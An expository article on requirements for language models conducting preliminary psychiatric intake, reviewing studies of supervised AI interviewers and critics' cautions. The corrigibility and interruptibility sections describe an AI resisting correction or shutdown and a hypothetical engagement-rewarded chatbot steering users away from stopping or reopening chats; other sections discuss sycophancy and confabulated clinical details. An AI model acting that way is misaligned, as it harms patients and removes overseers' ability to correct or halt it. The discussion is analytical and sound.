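# Requirements for clinically deployed language models: accuracy, correctability and human interruptibility in preliminary psychiatric assessment

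## Preliminary psychiatric assessment and the three requirements

A preliminary psychiatric assessment, or intake, is the first structured collection of information about a person's symptoms, history and risk, before a clinician makes a diagnosis. A clinician normally does this in an interview, but clinicians are scarce. Grabb, Lamparth and Vasan (2024) report in *Risks from Language Models for Automated Mental Healthcare* that fewer than one in five psychiatrists see new patients and that the average wait for a first in-person appointment can exceed two months. Some clinics and researchers are therefore considering whether a large language model, a program that can hold a conversation in text, could interview people while they wait.

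Researchers have proposed three requirements for a model in that role. It must assess people accurately without misleading the patient or the clinician, change its assessment when someone validly corrects it, and allow a patient or practitioner to halt it. Few people would object to them, but what they mean in practice depends on what an intake involves.

### What happens in an intake

The American Psychiatric Association's *Practice Guidelines for the Psychiatric Evaluation of Adults, Third Edition*, describe an interview that commonly opens with the reason for the visit and open-ended questions. The questions then narrow to how severe each symptom is, when it began, how it has fluctuated and what the patient thinks triggers it. The clinician also takes a history of earlier diagnoses, past treatments with their doses and effects, hospital stays, trauma, alcohol and drug use, medical illness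 and current medicines. Much of this history helps rule out other explanations. *APA Updates Guidelines on Psychiatric Evaluation in Adults* (Armstrong, 2016) notes that substance use and medical conditions can produce the same anxiety, depression, mania or psychosis as a psychiatric disorder.

While asking questions, the clinician also conducts a mental state examination, which describes how the person looks, speaks, feels, thinks and perceives at that moment. Some of this information comes from what the patient reports, and much of it comes from observation. The American Psychiatric Association includes gait, involuntary movements, fluency of speech and marks of self-injury on the skin. Observation also guides the questions. A tremor, for example, may lead the clinician to ask about alcohol withdrawal. A model that works through typed text cannot make these observations.

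The clinician must then judge risk. Questions about suicide cover current thoughts (including passive thoughts of death), plans, intent and earlier attempts. If the patient has such thoughts now, the clinician also asks about access to firearms or other means, reasons for living, and what the patient would do if the symptoms worsened. The guidelines call for a written estimate of the risk and a similar inquiry into violence towards others. Clinicians can underestimate or overestimate the risk. Armstrong points out that an assessment for aggression can flag people who pose no danger, which can lead to needless hospitalization.

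An intake yields a provisional differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain the patient's presentation. It also supports triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Under-triage, or rating a case as less urgent than it is, is especially serious when the waiting list is long, because nobody may look at the case again for weeks.

The Association rates the evidence for all of its guideline statements as low, partly because some of the necessary trials would be unethical, such as one that randomly assigned depressed patients to go without questions about suicide. The guidelines rest largely on expert consensus, and the Association does not endorse using them as a checklist. They already allow patients to complete an electronic or paper form before the visit as a starting point for the interview. Patients would also use a language model before seeing the clinician,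 but it could choose its next question based on the last answer, as an interviewer does.

### Why the conversation is the main instrument

In much of medicine, a measurement can check what the interview suggested. *How pharmacology can aid in the diagnosis of mental disorders* gives the examples of a blood pressure reading for hypertension, creatinine clearance for renal failure and an X-ray for a fracture. Apart from dementia, most mental disorders have no unequivocal marker. Psychiatrists order blood, urine and imaging tests, but according to *Validated metabolomic biomarkers in psychiatric disorders*, these rule out physical causes, and no test definitively confirms a psychiatric diagnosis. Two psychiatrists may reach different opinions on the same case.

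This could change. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) proposes a process for adding biological markers to the DSM, the manual that defines psychiatric diagnoses in the United States. WBHM's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis* (2026) names as a candidate C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation that is elevated in some people with major depression. Becker's Behavioral Health's *APA explores biomarkers' potential to reshape mental health diagnosis* reports that the Association acknowledges in its own paper that such markers still lack validation for routine use.

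The assessment therefore depends mostly on the interview, and how the interviewer asks questions can change the result. Nordgaard, Sass and Parnas (2012), in *The psychiatric interview*, describe a 27-year-old man who was interviewed on two separate occasions. In the fully structured interview, he said no when asked whether he had ever experienced thoughts that were not his own being put into his head. In the conversational one, the interviewer started from his trouble concentrating and kept asking him to say more, until he described "solemn" thoughts that seemed to come from elsewhere and that he believed God was sending him. The structured interview led to a diagnosis of major depression, while the conversational one suggested a disorder on the schizophrenia spectrum.

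That is a single case, chosen to illustrate an argument. *Does method matter?* (Kvig and Nilssen, 2023) offers some wider support. It found poor agreement for the diagnoses that structured interviews generated among 55 first-admission inpatients at a facility for psychotic disorders. But psychiatrists had a reason to adopt structure. Nordgaard and colleagues recount that British and American clinicians once had markedly different diagnostic habits, that standardized interviews reduced the difference, and that entirely free-form interviewing is notoriously unreliable. They prefer a middle course, in which an experienced psychiatrist must cover a list of topics but lets the conversation set the order. A language model can record every answer faithfully and still reach the wrong diagnosis because it asked a question in a way that the patient did not recognize as describing his experience.

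### Where the requirements come from

Grabb and colleagues describe a more ambitious system than an intake interviewer. They define task-autonomous AI in mental healthcare as an agent, built on a language model, that breaks treatment goals into subtasks and works through them in a loop, with varying amounts of human approval. However, one of their examples is close to an intake. A clinic has a waiting list of people with depressive symptoms, and the system sorts them by diagnosis and urgency, using medical records, rating scales and presenting symptoms. The system then treats the milder cases itself. Grabb and colleagues present this approach for discussion and expressly do not endorse it.

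They propose five default behaviours, in rough order of priority:

1. Discourage and prevent harm to the user.
2. Discourage and prevent harm to others.
3. Avoid sycophancy, that is, agreeing with a person because they assert or want something and not because the evidence supports it.
4. Respect the user's autonomy in decisions about their own health.
5. Encourage human flourishing in a prosocial manner.

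What a clinic wants from a system can conflict with what a patient needs. A clinic worried about liability may want a system that refuses to discuss suicide at all, while a patient may need that discussion. Grabb and colleagues say it is unclear who should have authority over the outcome.

Besides these behaviours, the researchers want the system as a whole to have certain properties. It should be reliable, meaning that it triages appropriately, diagnoses accurately and consistently recommends evidence-based treatment. It should be legible, so that people can see how it reached a decision, and corrigible, so that they can correct and adjust it. It should also be interruptible, so that a user can stop an intervention. The researchers want all of this in place before deployment, and none of the fourteen models they tested in simulated emergencies seemed ready to them.

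In a position paper in *DICE*, Shrivastava and Aoyagui (2025) argue that general benchmark scores are a poor guide to how a model will behave in a particular workplace, and that the people who would deploy it should define which dimensions of its behaviour matter there. They imagine a psychiatrist who wants to cut waiting times by having language models assist in preliminary evaluations. Along with harm prevention and sycophancy, this psychiatrist might examine diagnostic accuracy, corrigibility and "interruptability". They describe each of these last three in about a sentence, call their dimensions illustrative and leave the psychiatrist to decide how to measure them. A clinic that adopted the list would therefore still have most of the work to do.

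The requirements also changed between the two papers. The psychiatrist's list no longer includes legibility, although the related idea of explainability appears in a parallel example about a high school. Grabb and colleagues give the user the power to stop, and Shrivastava and Aoyagui add a practitioner who can intervene. Corrigibility changed most. In 2024 it meant that people could correct and adjust the system, while in 2025 it means that the model recognizes a correction during a conversation and changes its response.

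### Accuracy, and for whom

An accurate assessment gets the differential and the urgency right and leaves neither reader with a false belief. Whether it is right depends on the standard used. Shrivastava and Aoyagui left accuracy off their list of universal dimensions because many settings have no well-defined ground truth, but they included it on the psychiatrist's list, where the ground truth is usually another clinician's judgement.

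The dataset they suggest for the purpose, MENTAT, shows the difficulty. Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, built it from 203 questions by practising clinicians on diagnosis, treatment, monitoring, triage and documentation. Each diagnosis question has a single correct answer. The clinicians wrote the triage and documentation questions to have several plausible answers, and eight experts rated the options from 0 to 100. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement ranged from slightly below zero to 0.8. Because these questions were meant to be ambiguous, the figures do not estimate how often psychiatrists disagree in an ordinary clinic, but they do show that qualified people can differ over whom to admit.

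Lamparth and colleagues turned the ratings into preferences. In the basic version of their model every answer option has a score β, and the probability that experts prefer option i to option j is

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βj − βi)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as option i's score moves further above the other's. A fuller version accounts for some raters being stricter than others. Accuracy in triage then means choosing what a panel of clinicians would tend to choose. The panel here was American, and the paper advises against using the dataset for other health systems. A clinic could instead use the treating psychiatrist's eventual diagnosis as its standard, and the same model might then score quite differently.

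Written questions also supply the facts that an intake interview has to elicit. To test the interview itself, evaluators need someone or something to play the patient. A standardized patient is a person in that role, and a simulated patient is a language model in that role. Simulated patients are cheaper to run many times but may be less like real patients.

Whether an assessment misleads depends partly on who reads it. A patient may take "possible bipolar disorder" as a verdict. Withholding the possibility also has a drawback, since the American Psychiatric Association recommends that clinicians explain the differential diagnosis to patients. Clinicians may be misled by confabulation, in which the model records or states clinical details that the patient never gave. Someone who reads only the summary is unlikely to notice these. Clinicians may also show automation bias, a human reviewer's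 tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. The model can reduce these risks through abstention, which means withholding a diagnosis when the evidence is insufficient. Shrivastava and Aoyagui discuss a similar idea, epistemic honesty, and observe that an overly hesitant model is impractical to use.

### Two meanings of corrigibility

Correctability is the model's readiness to change a wrong statement or assessment when someone gives it a valid correction. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which corrections are valid. A patient usually knows best whether she slept last night, but a psychiatrist is generally better placed to judge whether her sleeplessness amounts to mania, and a pharmacy record may contradict them both. The 2025 description doesn't specify whose corrections count or what the model should do when two people's corrections conflict. A model that accepted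 everyone's corrections would be sycophantic, but it would look highly correctable in a careless test.

Some authors, including Shrivastava and Aoyagui, call this property corrigibility. The word has an older, different meaning in AI alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, quote the definition that Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. Under that definition, a corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them, it tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it later. The definition addresses the concern that a capable system may have an incentive to resist correction, since it is more likely to achieve its objective if nobody changes that objective.

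A system can have either property without the other. A chatbot might keep a mistaken diagnosis despite a patient's accurate objection, yet let its developer retrain it or switch it off without interference. It would meet the alignment theorist's definition but leave the patient with the wrong diagnosis. A chatbot that handled every clinical correction well could, in principle, still resist a shutdown.

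### Halting, and the state after a halt

Human interruptibility is the ability of a patient or practitioner to halt the interaction at any time and have it stay halted. Grabb and colleagues cite Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* for the idea. The paper's running example is a chatbot whose training rewards it for keeping people in conversation. Such a system might shape the conversation so that the user never asks to stop, or might open a new chat window after the user has asked, and the user is in control only if it does neither.

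The two mental health papers do not specify what should happen after an interruption. Closing the window may be enough for a shopping assistant, but in an intake the patient may have just disclosed something dangerous, and a half-finished record may look complete to its reader. A safe halt leaves the patient with a route to human help and the record marked as incomplete. This does not settle what to do when a patient wants to leave immediately after describing a plan for suicide. Grabb and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether discouragement in a chat is enough in such a case or whether people will expect the system to call an ambulance.

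### One patient on the waiting list

Ruth is an invented patient. She is 38, works as a dispatcher for a haulage firm, and has waited nine weeks since her family doctor referred her for depression. The clinic offers her a typed interview with a language model, and a psychiatrist will read a summary of it.

She describes exhaustion and a loss of interest in almost everything since the autumn. When the model asks about earlier episodes, she mentions that last spring she hardly slept for five days, and the model notes insomnia. She objects that she was not tired at all; she repainted the kitchen at night and spent her savings on a van. Her correction is valid because she knows this at first hand, and the model has to move bipolar disorder up the differential as well as change the word "insomnia". This matters for treatment because the American Psychiatric Association's guidelines give antidepressants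 for depressive episodes in bipolar disorder as an example of a treatment that may help less or harm more.

A few minutes later Ruth asks the model to leave out bipolar disorder, saying that her brother has it and she is nothing like him. She is entitled to have her view in the record, but deleting the possibility to please her would be sycophancy. She has offered no evidence against it, and her brother's diagnosis is if anything a reason to keep it in.

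The model cannot see that a patient's hands shake or that her clothes have become too large. If its summary describes her movements and appearance as normal, that is confabulation. An accurate summary would record that no one has examined them.

The questions about risk come next. Ruth writes that some mornings she would not mind not waking up. In reply to the model's question about whether she has thought about ending her life, she types that she wants to stop. The interview has to end there, without coaxing her to continue or messaging her an hour later to restart it. To end safely, it also has to leave her with a way to reach a person immediately, and the clinic needs to know that she left before answering. A summary that she "reported no suicidal plan" would be literally true but could leave her in the routine queue.

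The psychiatrist reads the summary the next morning, checks Ruth's prescriptions and finds that last spring she was taking a high dose of prednisone, a steroid that can cause sleeplessness and elation. She enters this as a correction. Ruth's account of those five days still stands, but its likely explanation has changed. The model should now list a reaction to the drug alongside bipolar disorder, without choosing between them. If the first summary had presented bipolar disorder as settled, the psychiatrist might never have checked the prescriptions.

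## The case for supervised use: the model gathers, the clinician decides

In Ruth's case, a model took the history and a psychiatrist found the steroid. Supporters of supervised use want to keep that division of work. The model interviews the patient and writes a summary, and a clinician who is accountable for the result decides what the summary means. On this view, the model has to collect the history well enough that the psychiatrist can do more with the time available, but it doesn't have to match a psychiatrist.

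### Waiting lists and short appointments

The case for supervised use begins with patients' limited access to clinicians. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht et al., 2023) reports figures for NHS Talking Therapies, England's public service for psychological treatment of conditions such as anxiety and depression. Between 2021 and 2022, 31% of referrals dropped off the waiting list before treatment started, 9% of patients waited more than six weeks for an assessment, and 47% waited more than 28 days between the assessment and their first treatment session. Services spend up to a quarter of their annual budget on assessments. Rollwage and colleagues doubt that hiring can solve the problem, because qualified staff are in short supply nationally.

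Supporters compare the model's interview with weeks of waiting in which nobody asks the patient anything. A psychiatrist's interview may well be better, but a patient in the fifth week of a wait cannot have one yet. Answering questions does not treat anyone, so the comparison is fair only if the model's interview brings urgent cases forward or shortens the later work enough for clinicians to see more people.

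Appointments are also short. Korean clinicians interviewed for *Toward Flexible Psychiatric History-Taking and Visualization* (Jung, Vo and colleagues, 2026) said they often struggle to cover a patient's main problems in about 30 minutes. Some patients leave frustrated because they could not say everything they wanted to. In the pilots for *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), 35 medical students and clinicians interviewed simulated patients by chat for eight minutes at a time. They frequently ran out of time, so the researchers switched to a single 20-minute interview. If a model has already covered the routine questions, the clinician can spend the appointment on those that need judgement.

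Supporters also argue that a model can improve the patient history, because it can ask every patient the essential questions, however busy the clinic is, and because some patients will tell a machine things they would keep from a person.

### What clinicians ask for

Jung and colleagues, most of them at KAIST, a South Korean university, based the design of their interviewer on conversations with four psychiatrists and two clinical psychologists. In the hospitals these clinicians described, a resident (a clinician in training) usually takes the history before the psychiatrist conducts the main diagnostic interview. The clinicians thought a model could help with the resident's part. They wanted it to adapt its questions to the patient's answers, finish on time, listen well and summarize the result, but not to make the diagnosis.

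The interviewer that Jung and colleagues built begins by asking what brings the patient in. If the reply is not relevant, clear, informative and detailed enough, it asks up to two follow-up questions. Then, unless time has run out or it has enough information, it revises its list of possible disorders, looks up which symptoms and difficulties in daily life it has yet to ask about, and chooses the next question based on clinical importance and the time left. This resembles the middle course that Nordgaard and colleagues prefer.

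The clinician then sees a screen with the transcript on one side and a summary on the other. Clicking an item in the summary highlights the patient's words in the transcript. Ruth's psychiatrist could click "insomnia" and find her account of painting the kitchen at night. The screen also lists important topics the interviewer did not reach, so a gap in the history is not mistaken for a normal finding.

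Jung and colleagues tested the interviewer on 1,440 simulated patients, each with one of eight combinations of common disorders and one of six conversational styles. They measured completeness, the share of essential items the interviewer collected by a given minute. For plain-speaking patients with insomnia, depression or generalized anxiety, completeness passed 90% within ten minutes. For patients with both depression and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), it reached only 78% after 30 minutes, because remarks about stress and guilt drew the questions towards depression. The times come from a virtual clock, which estimated how long people would take to read, think and type. Jung and colleagues regard the results as an upper limit on the interviewer's performance with real patients.

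They then asked 19 clinicians (12 psychiatrists and seven clinical psychologists) to review five of the conversations each. On a five-point scale, their scores averaged 3.96 for the structure of the interview, 3.84 for its technique and 3.69 for the information it provided for diagnosis. One clinician compared the interviewer to a first-year resident. Another said it covered at least eight of the nine criteria for major depression, many of which the clinician had missed in their own first year. Eleven praised it for keeping a clear structure while adapting to the patient, but five thought it missed emotional nuance or failed to explore particular episodes and personal history.

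The clinicians disagreed about how the model should use the time available. Ten valued broad coverage and nine wanted it to explore the patient's story in more depth. They also disagreed about how far it should ask about suicide and trauma. Some said that nobody can assess depression properly without asking about suicidal thoughts, and that a patient might find it easier to answer a machine. Others feared reactions that a model could not manage, and wanted it to establish only whether the problem exists and leave the details to a clinician.

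Jung and colleagues conclude that no single interviewing style will suit everyone. They propose treating the model as a "coachable apprentice". A psychiatrist could tell it which questions to include or avoid, correct its misreadings and set its tone, either for one disorder or for all patients. The 19 clinicians did not coach the system themselves. They read finished conversations with simulated patients, so their ratings show that the design appeals to clinicians, but not how it would work in a busy clinic. *Design and Challenges of Mental Health Assessment Tools* (2025) reports a smaller set of feedback, in which counsellors and doctors who tried an AI assessment tool also approved of its basic functions but complained of rigid language.

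### What patients ask for

No patients took part in the KAIST study. *A Conditional Companion* (Purohit and Heuer, 2026) reports interviews with 20 people in the United Kingdom who reported diagnoses such as depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder and who already used chatbots for support. Most used ChatGPT. The chatbots were general-purpose products that no clinician supervised, but the interviews offer some evidence of how people with mental health conditions might respond to a typed intake.

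Many of them valued immediate access. One woman had turned to a chatbot after hearing that she might wait four months or more for help. Others found it easier to disclose things to a chatbot. A man who had withheld information from his therapist felt able to share it with ChatGPT because it would not judge him, and another could ask a chatbot about sexual anxiety but found the subject hard to raise with a doctor. Some preferred typing because they could take time to find the right words.

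The participants used chatbots for mild or moderate distress but wanted a person in a crisis. They preferred clear routes to human help over a ban. One found it useful when a chatbot told her to call her family doctor. Several asked for control over what a chatbot remembers, and some found long blocks of text overwhelming. Another complained that ChatGPT had never given him a questionnaire to see how severe his problems were, as an intake interviewer would.

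Some participants wanted chatbots to work with their clinicians. One suggested that ChatGPT could tell her therapist how she was feeling, and another that a care provider could review the conversations. This fits the supervised model, but it may weaken the argument that patients find it easier to disclose things to a chatbot. The man who told ChatGPT what he had kept from his therapist did so in a conversation that no therapist would read. He might be more guarded if he knew that a psychiatrist would see the transcript. Patients have to know who will read their answers before they decide what to disclose, so a clinic can't avoid this problem by mentioning the psychiatrist only afterwards.

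Participants in Purohit and Heuer's study liked being able to direct the conversation, but the researchers call this an illusion of control, since someone in distress may not choose the direction that helps. In an intake, a patient could steer away from the topic the clinician most needs to hear about. The study excluded people with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia, and all its participants had already chosen to use a chatbot, so it cannot show how a person with paranoid beliefs, or one who distrusts the technology, would react to an automated interview.

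### Guardrailed AMIE: the physician approves every diagnosis

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe the most detailed supervised design. AMIE is Google's experimental medical interviewer. The guardrailed version, g-AMIE, may take a history but may not give individual medical advice, which the researchers define as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to that patient. It works as follows:

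1. A language model takes the patient's history by text, updating a summary of the case before each reply.
2. When it has enough information for a first differential diagnosis, or reaches a limit on the number of turns, it starts asking questions that help to separate the possible conditions.
3. It summarizes the history for the patient, asks whether the summary is right and invites questions. It then explains that a physician will receive the transcript.
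4. Throughout the conversation, a second component checks every message for individual advice before the patient sees it, and can revise the message up to three times.
5. A third component writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps.
6. A physician reads the note beside the full transcript and can edit it. The physician then approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

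The physician can do the last step at any time, so nobody has to be available while the patient is typing. Vedadi and colleagues call this asynchronous oversight.

The g-AMIE study used 60 general medicine scenarios, which actors performed as standardized patients. Each actor took the same scenario to g-AMIE, to an early-career primary care physician, and to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold individual advice. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the notes without knowing who or what had taken the history.

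Independent physicians judged that g-AMIE withheld advice in 90% of consultations, about the same as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants (91.7%) and more often than the physicians (71.7%). It covered 64.2% of the warning symptoms that the scenario writers had listed, more than either human group. Its leading diagnosis matched the true condition in 81.7% of cases, as scored automatically, against 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the physicians. The actors also preferred g-AMIE. The comparison favours g-AMIE in some ways, because the clinicians were working by text under an unfamiliar rule with no special training, and Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating the results as a measure of ordinary practice. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

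The evidence on the supervision itself is less encouraging. The reviewing physicians approved g-AMIE's message to the patient, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. But their edits failed to improve the quality of its diagnoses in 93.3% of cases, and made it worse in 21.7%. The independent evaluators thought the edits to the message were inappropriate in 43.3% of cases.

This may be because the reviewers had no training in the task, or because a good draft leaves more room for harm than for improvement. Some of their edits also added safety advice or removed confabulations, which the diagnostic scores would not capture well. Vedadi and colleagues report that the reviewers consistently corrected confabulations. In one potentially serious error, a note missed a patient's upper right abdominal pain and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A physician with the transcript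 can catch such an error. The study supports human review more as a check on the facts than as a way to improve the model's diagnosis.

These results may not carry over to psychiatry. A physician who doubts a diagnosis of an inflamed gallbladder can order a scan, while a psychiatrist usually has to talk to the patient again. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) notes that evaluations of conversational medical AI have largely left out psychiatric patients.

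### Limbic Access: a chatbot in routine use

Limbic Access, a commercial chatbot, already collects information before mental health assessments in England. It appears on the website of a Talking Therapies service, where people can refer themselves for treatment. The chatbot first checks whether the person is eligible, for example by age and location, and collects the details the service needs for a referral. The person can then submit the referral or continue to clinical questions. About 97% continue, describing their symptoms in their own words and completing standard questionnaires, including the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety.

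The service uses the answers to set the length of the assessment, with longer appointments for complex or severe cases. The person can book through the chatbot. A clinician reads the information in the patient's record before carrying out the assessment. *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*, a 2026 study of the same tool, adds that the chatbot directs people who report an acute risk, such as suicidal intent, to emergency services and alerts the clinic.

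Rollwage and colleagues studied 64,862 patients in nine services run by one provider between November 2021 and August 2022. About a third had used the chatbot, and the rest had come by telephone, web form, family doctor's referral or another route. Clinicians spent less time assessing the patients who had used the chatbot. These patients also waited less, dropped out less often, were less likely to change later to a treatment of different intensity, and were more likely to recover.

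This is the strongest real-world evidence for the supervised approach, but it does not show that the chatbot caused all these improvements. Patients chose their own route into the service, and those who are comfortable with a website may differ from those whose doctor refers them. The researchers adjusted for severity but had no demographic information about the comparison group. They also measured severity by the level of treatment the service assigned, which the chatbot's information may have influenced. Several of the researchers worked for Limbic, which sells the tool.

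Rollwage and colleagues compared chatbot users who gave clinical information with those who gave only the minimum to find out what produced the benefits. They concluded that having the information before the assessment was critical. That is plausible, and supporters of supervised intake would predict it, but only 686 people had given the minimum, compared with 20,860 who completed the clinical questions. People who decline to answer questions about their symptoms may also be less committed to treatment. Some of the reduction in waiting may have come from direct booking, which a clinic could introduce without AI.

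The result is also weak evidence about large language models. The two studies describe Limbic Access as using questionnaires, free text and machine learning that infers likely diagnoses, but they do not mention a large language model. Data collection for the larger study ended three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Limbic uses language models in a separate app, Limbic Care. *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* (2025) describes a version that used GPT-4 to help patients with exercises between group therapy sessions, and *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (2026) reports a randomized trial of the app. Both papers concern support with treatment, so neither shows how well a language model conducts an intake.

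### Does the review use up the time saved?

The supervised approach assumes that the clinician has time to review the model's work. If that review takes as long as taking the history would have done, the clinic has gained little. Suppose that an interview normally takes T minutes. With a model, the clinician spends R minutes reviewing its work and then needs a further interview of S minutes. The clinic saves the clinician's time only if

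R + S < T.

In the g-AMIE study, S was zero whenever the physician approved the message without a follow-up. Reviewing a case took about 60% of the time a physician had needed for a full text consultation in an earlier study. This comparison is between different studies, and physicians work slowly when they have to type a consultation. The reviewers said that reading and editing took considerable effort. They spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's notes than on the clinicians', probably because g-AMIE's were longer.

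A psychiatrist will usually still want to see the patient, so S will not be zero. If a review took 60% of a 30-minute appointment, or 18 minutes, the interview that followed would have to last less than 12 minutes to save any time. That proportion may be too high for psychiatry, where the reviewer would not have to finish the case from the transcript alone. Limbic Access is a more relevant comparison because a clinician still assessed every patient who reached assessment, and those assessments were shorter. But Rollwage and colleagues measured the length of the assessment, which may leave out time clinicians spent reading the chatbot's report beforehand.

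In the Korean hospitals, the model would mainly save residents' time. It would shorten the psychiatrist's own interview only if the history it took were better than the resident's, or if the hospital gave residents more of the later work.

### Seeing enough and stepping in

Even with enough time, a clinician needs enough information to judge the case. Both g-AMIE and the KAIST interviewer show the full transcript, so the clinician can check the summary against what the patient typed. But a transcript leaves out tone of voice and manner of speech, which one of the Korean clinicians uses to judge the severity of depression. Limbic Access avoids much of this problem because the clinician then assesses the patient directly. A psychiatric service that copied g-AMIE's last step and approved a diagnosis from the transcript alone would lose that direct assessment and depend more on the reviewer resisting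 automation bias.

Finally, supervision depends on the clinician being able to step in. Several physicians in the g-AMIE study wanted more flexible ways to contact the patient or escalate the case than the two choices on their screen. Live supervision gives physicians more control. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan, whose physicians rate every reply within 15 minutes and can take over the conversation. But this requires a physician to be available for every conversation, which is difficult for clinics that hoped the model would make up for a shortage of physicians.

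Jung and colleagues suggest a compromise for hospitals. The model would stop exploring a subject if the patient became severely distressed, and would alert a clinician or hand the conversation over to one. This could work if the patient is typing in a waiting room with staff nearby. But if Ruth is at home at eleven at night, the alert is useful only if the clinic has someone on duty to answer it.

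## The case for restricting or delaying patient-facing assessment

A clinic with nobody on duty at eleven at night could decide not to let the model interview Ruth. Critics of patient-facing assessment often agree about the dangers but differ on what to do about them. Some think a model should never assess a patient. Others would allow it once developers have shown that it is safe. Still others would begin with a small, closely watched use and withdraw the model if it did harm.

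They also differ over what evidence could change their minds. No test result would satisfy someone who believes only a qualified person should assess patients. Someone who wants to wait would accept good results only if they came before the model was used with patients. Supporters of staged use think some of the evidence can come only from patients, so clinics have to collect it gradually and be ready to reverse the rollout.

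A 2025 Illinois law comes close to banning patient-facing assessment outright. Three senior American psychiatrists argue for delay in *Medical Morality vs Chatbot Morality* (2025), a commentary in Psychiatric Times. They condemn technology companies for releasing chatbots without stress-testing them, and want proof of safety and efficacy before any new one reaches the public. They think chatbots alone will never adequately replace psychiatrists, but they also expect the best psychiatric practice to need a chatbot's help. They might therefore accept a supervised intake chatbot that had passed such tests.

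### The problem of atypicality

Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025) argue for caution in more detail in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*. Their argument starts from the fact that a language model estimates a probability for each possible next word. After "The last King of France before the 1st Republic was Louis", for example, it might give "XVI" a probability of 99%. They call an output model-typical if the model is likely to produce it.

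Someone has to interpret the output. An interpretation is typical of a population if most of its members would share it. Most people would take "Do everyone a favour, please" as a mild request for help, but a person prone to paranoia might take it as a threat or an instruction to kill himself.

A model's likely reply usually suits readers in the general population. Garcia and colleagues argue that it suits psychiatric patients less often, because psychosis, intoxication or intellectual disability can change how a person understands words. They imagine a patient with under-treated paranoid schizophrenia who types that a cartel is after him and asks what to do. Advice to call the police or go into hiding would suit most people who wrote such a message, but it would confirm this patient's delusion. He might be pleased with the answer, so a clinic could not detect the harm by asking whether he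 was satisfied.

In the first example, the patient misunderstands the model, while in the cartel case the model's interpretation of the patient is wrong. A wrong interpretation during an intake will make the record wrong, but a clinician may still catch the error. If the patient misunderstands the model, the harm happens during the conversation, before any clinician has looked at it.

Garcia and colleagues argue that a more truthful model would not solve the problem, because language models will always produce some falsehoods and usually cannot find out whether, for example, a cartel really is after someone. Even a model that knew the truth would have to decide what to say. Suppose a patient writes that aliens are speaking into his brain and have chosen him for a mission, and the model correctly recognizes a delusion. A psychiatrist might acknowledge how important the experience is to him,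 which helps when trust is fragile or he is agitated. She might gently test the belief against reality if they already had a strong relationship, or change the subject if the delusion had little to do with his treatment. Playing along is generally harmful, but the choice among the other responses depends on his state of mind, their relationship and the treatment plan, and a typed message contains little information about these.

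The patients in these examples are hypothetical, and Garcia and colleagues did not test how any model would reply to them. A current model might well identify the cartel message as possibly delusional. The examples illustrate how harm could happen but can't be used to estimate how often it would.

### Why prompts and fine-tuning fall short

A developer could instruct the model to allow for psychiatric patients. Garcia and colleagues object that nobody has a systematic method for finding instructions that work, and that neither distressed patients nor busy doctors will learn to prompt well. The second objection matters little for an intake system, because the developer would write the instructions in advance, but the developer would still have to find ones that work by trial and error.

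Fine-tuning, or further training on specialized material, is more promising. A developer could use therapy transcripts from patients with a particular diagnosis. Garcia and colleagues expect this to work reasonably well for patients they call "typically atypical", whose thinking follows a well-studied pattern. However, patients with the same diagnosis can have different symptoms. The paper cites a count of 227 possible symptom combinations in major depression alone. Some patients also do not recognize their own symptoms, so their clinicians may not know about them either.

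Other patients are unusual even for their diagnosis. Garcia and colleagues describe someone with severe anxiety and occasional paranoid thoughts triggered by disruptions to routine. Heavy snow closes the only nearby grocery store when this person is afraid of running out of medication, and the partner who usually helps is stuck at work. A model trained on data from anxious patients might suggest waiting out the storm or calling the partner, which could make the patient feel even more alone.

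Garcia and colleagues agree that it would help if the model asked what was wrong before offering advice, but they point out that people in an acute crisis may be unable to explain their state of mind or tell which details matter. Questioning them by text can also add to their distress. A developer could try to fill the gaps with continuous data on the patient's location, heart rate and phone use, but this would threaten the patient's privacy, and knowing about the monitoring could worsen paranoid thoughts.

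A psychiatrist meeting this patient for the first time would not know most of these things either, so the fact that no developer can eliminate the problem does not by itself show that a psychiatrist would do better. Clinics need to know how often the model and the psychiatrist each make such mistakes, how serious the mistakes are and how soon anyone notices them. A psychiatrist in the room is better placed to notice, because she can see the patient's face tense, and she can then change her approach.

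### A model that only asks questions

Garcia and colleagues mainly discuss chatbots that offer support or advice, although they include triage among the uses they consider. An intake interviewer that withheld advice, as g-AMIE is meant to, would not tell the man to hide from the cartel. But they also argue that a question can be inappropriate though it is neither true nor false. Asking for someone's phone number is fine after a pleasant conversation but unwelcome from a stranger on the subway.

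A model could make similar errors during an intake. "How long has the cartel been following you?" assumes that the cartel exists. "Do you ever feel that people are watching you?" is an ordinary question for a psychiatrist to ask, but a patient who already distrusts the clinic's computer might take it as a hint that someone is. Even a sympathetic remark such as "That must be frightening" could sound like agreement.

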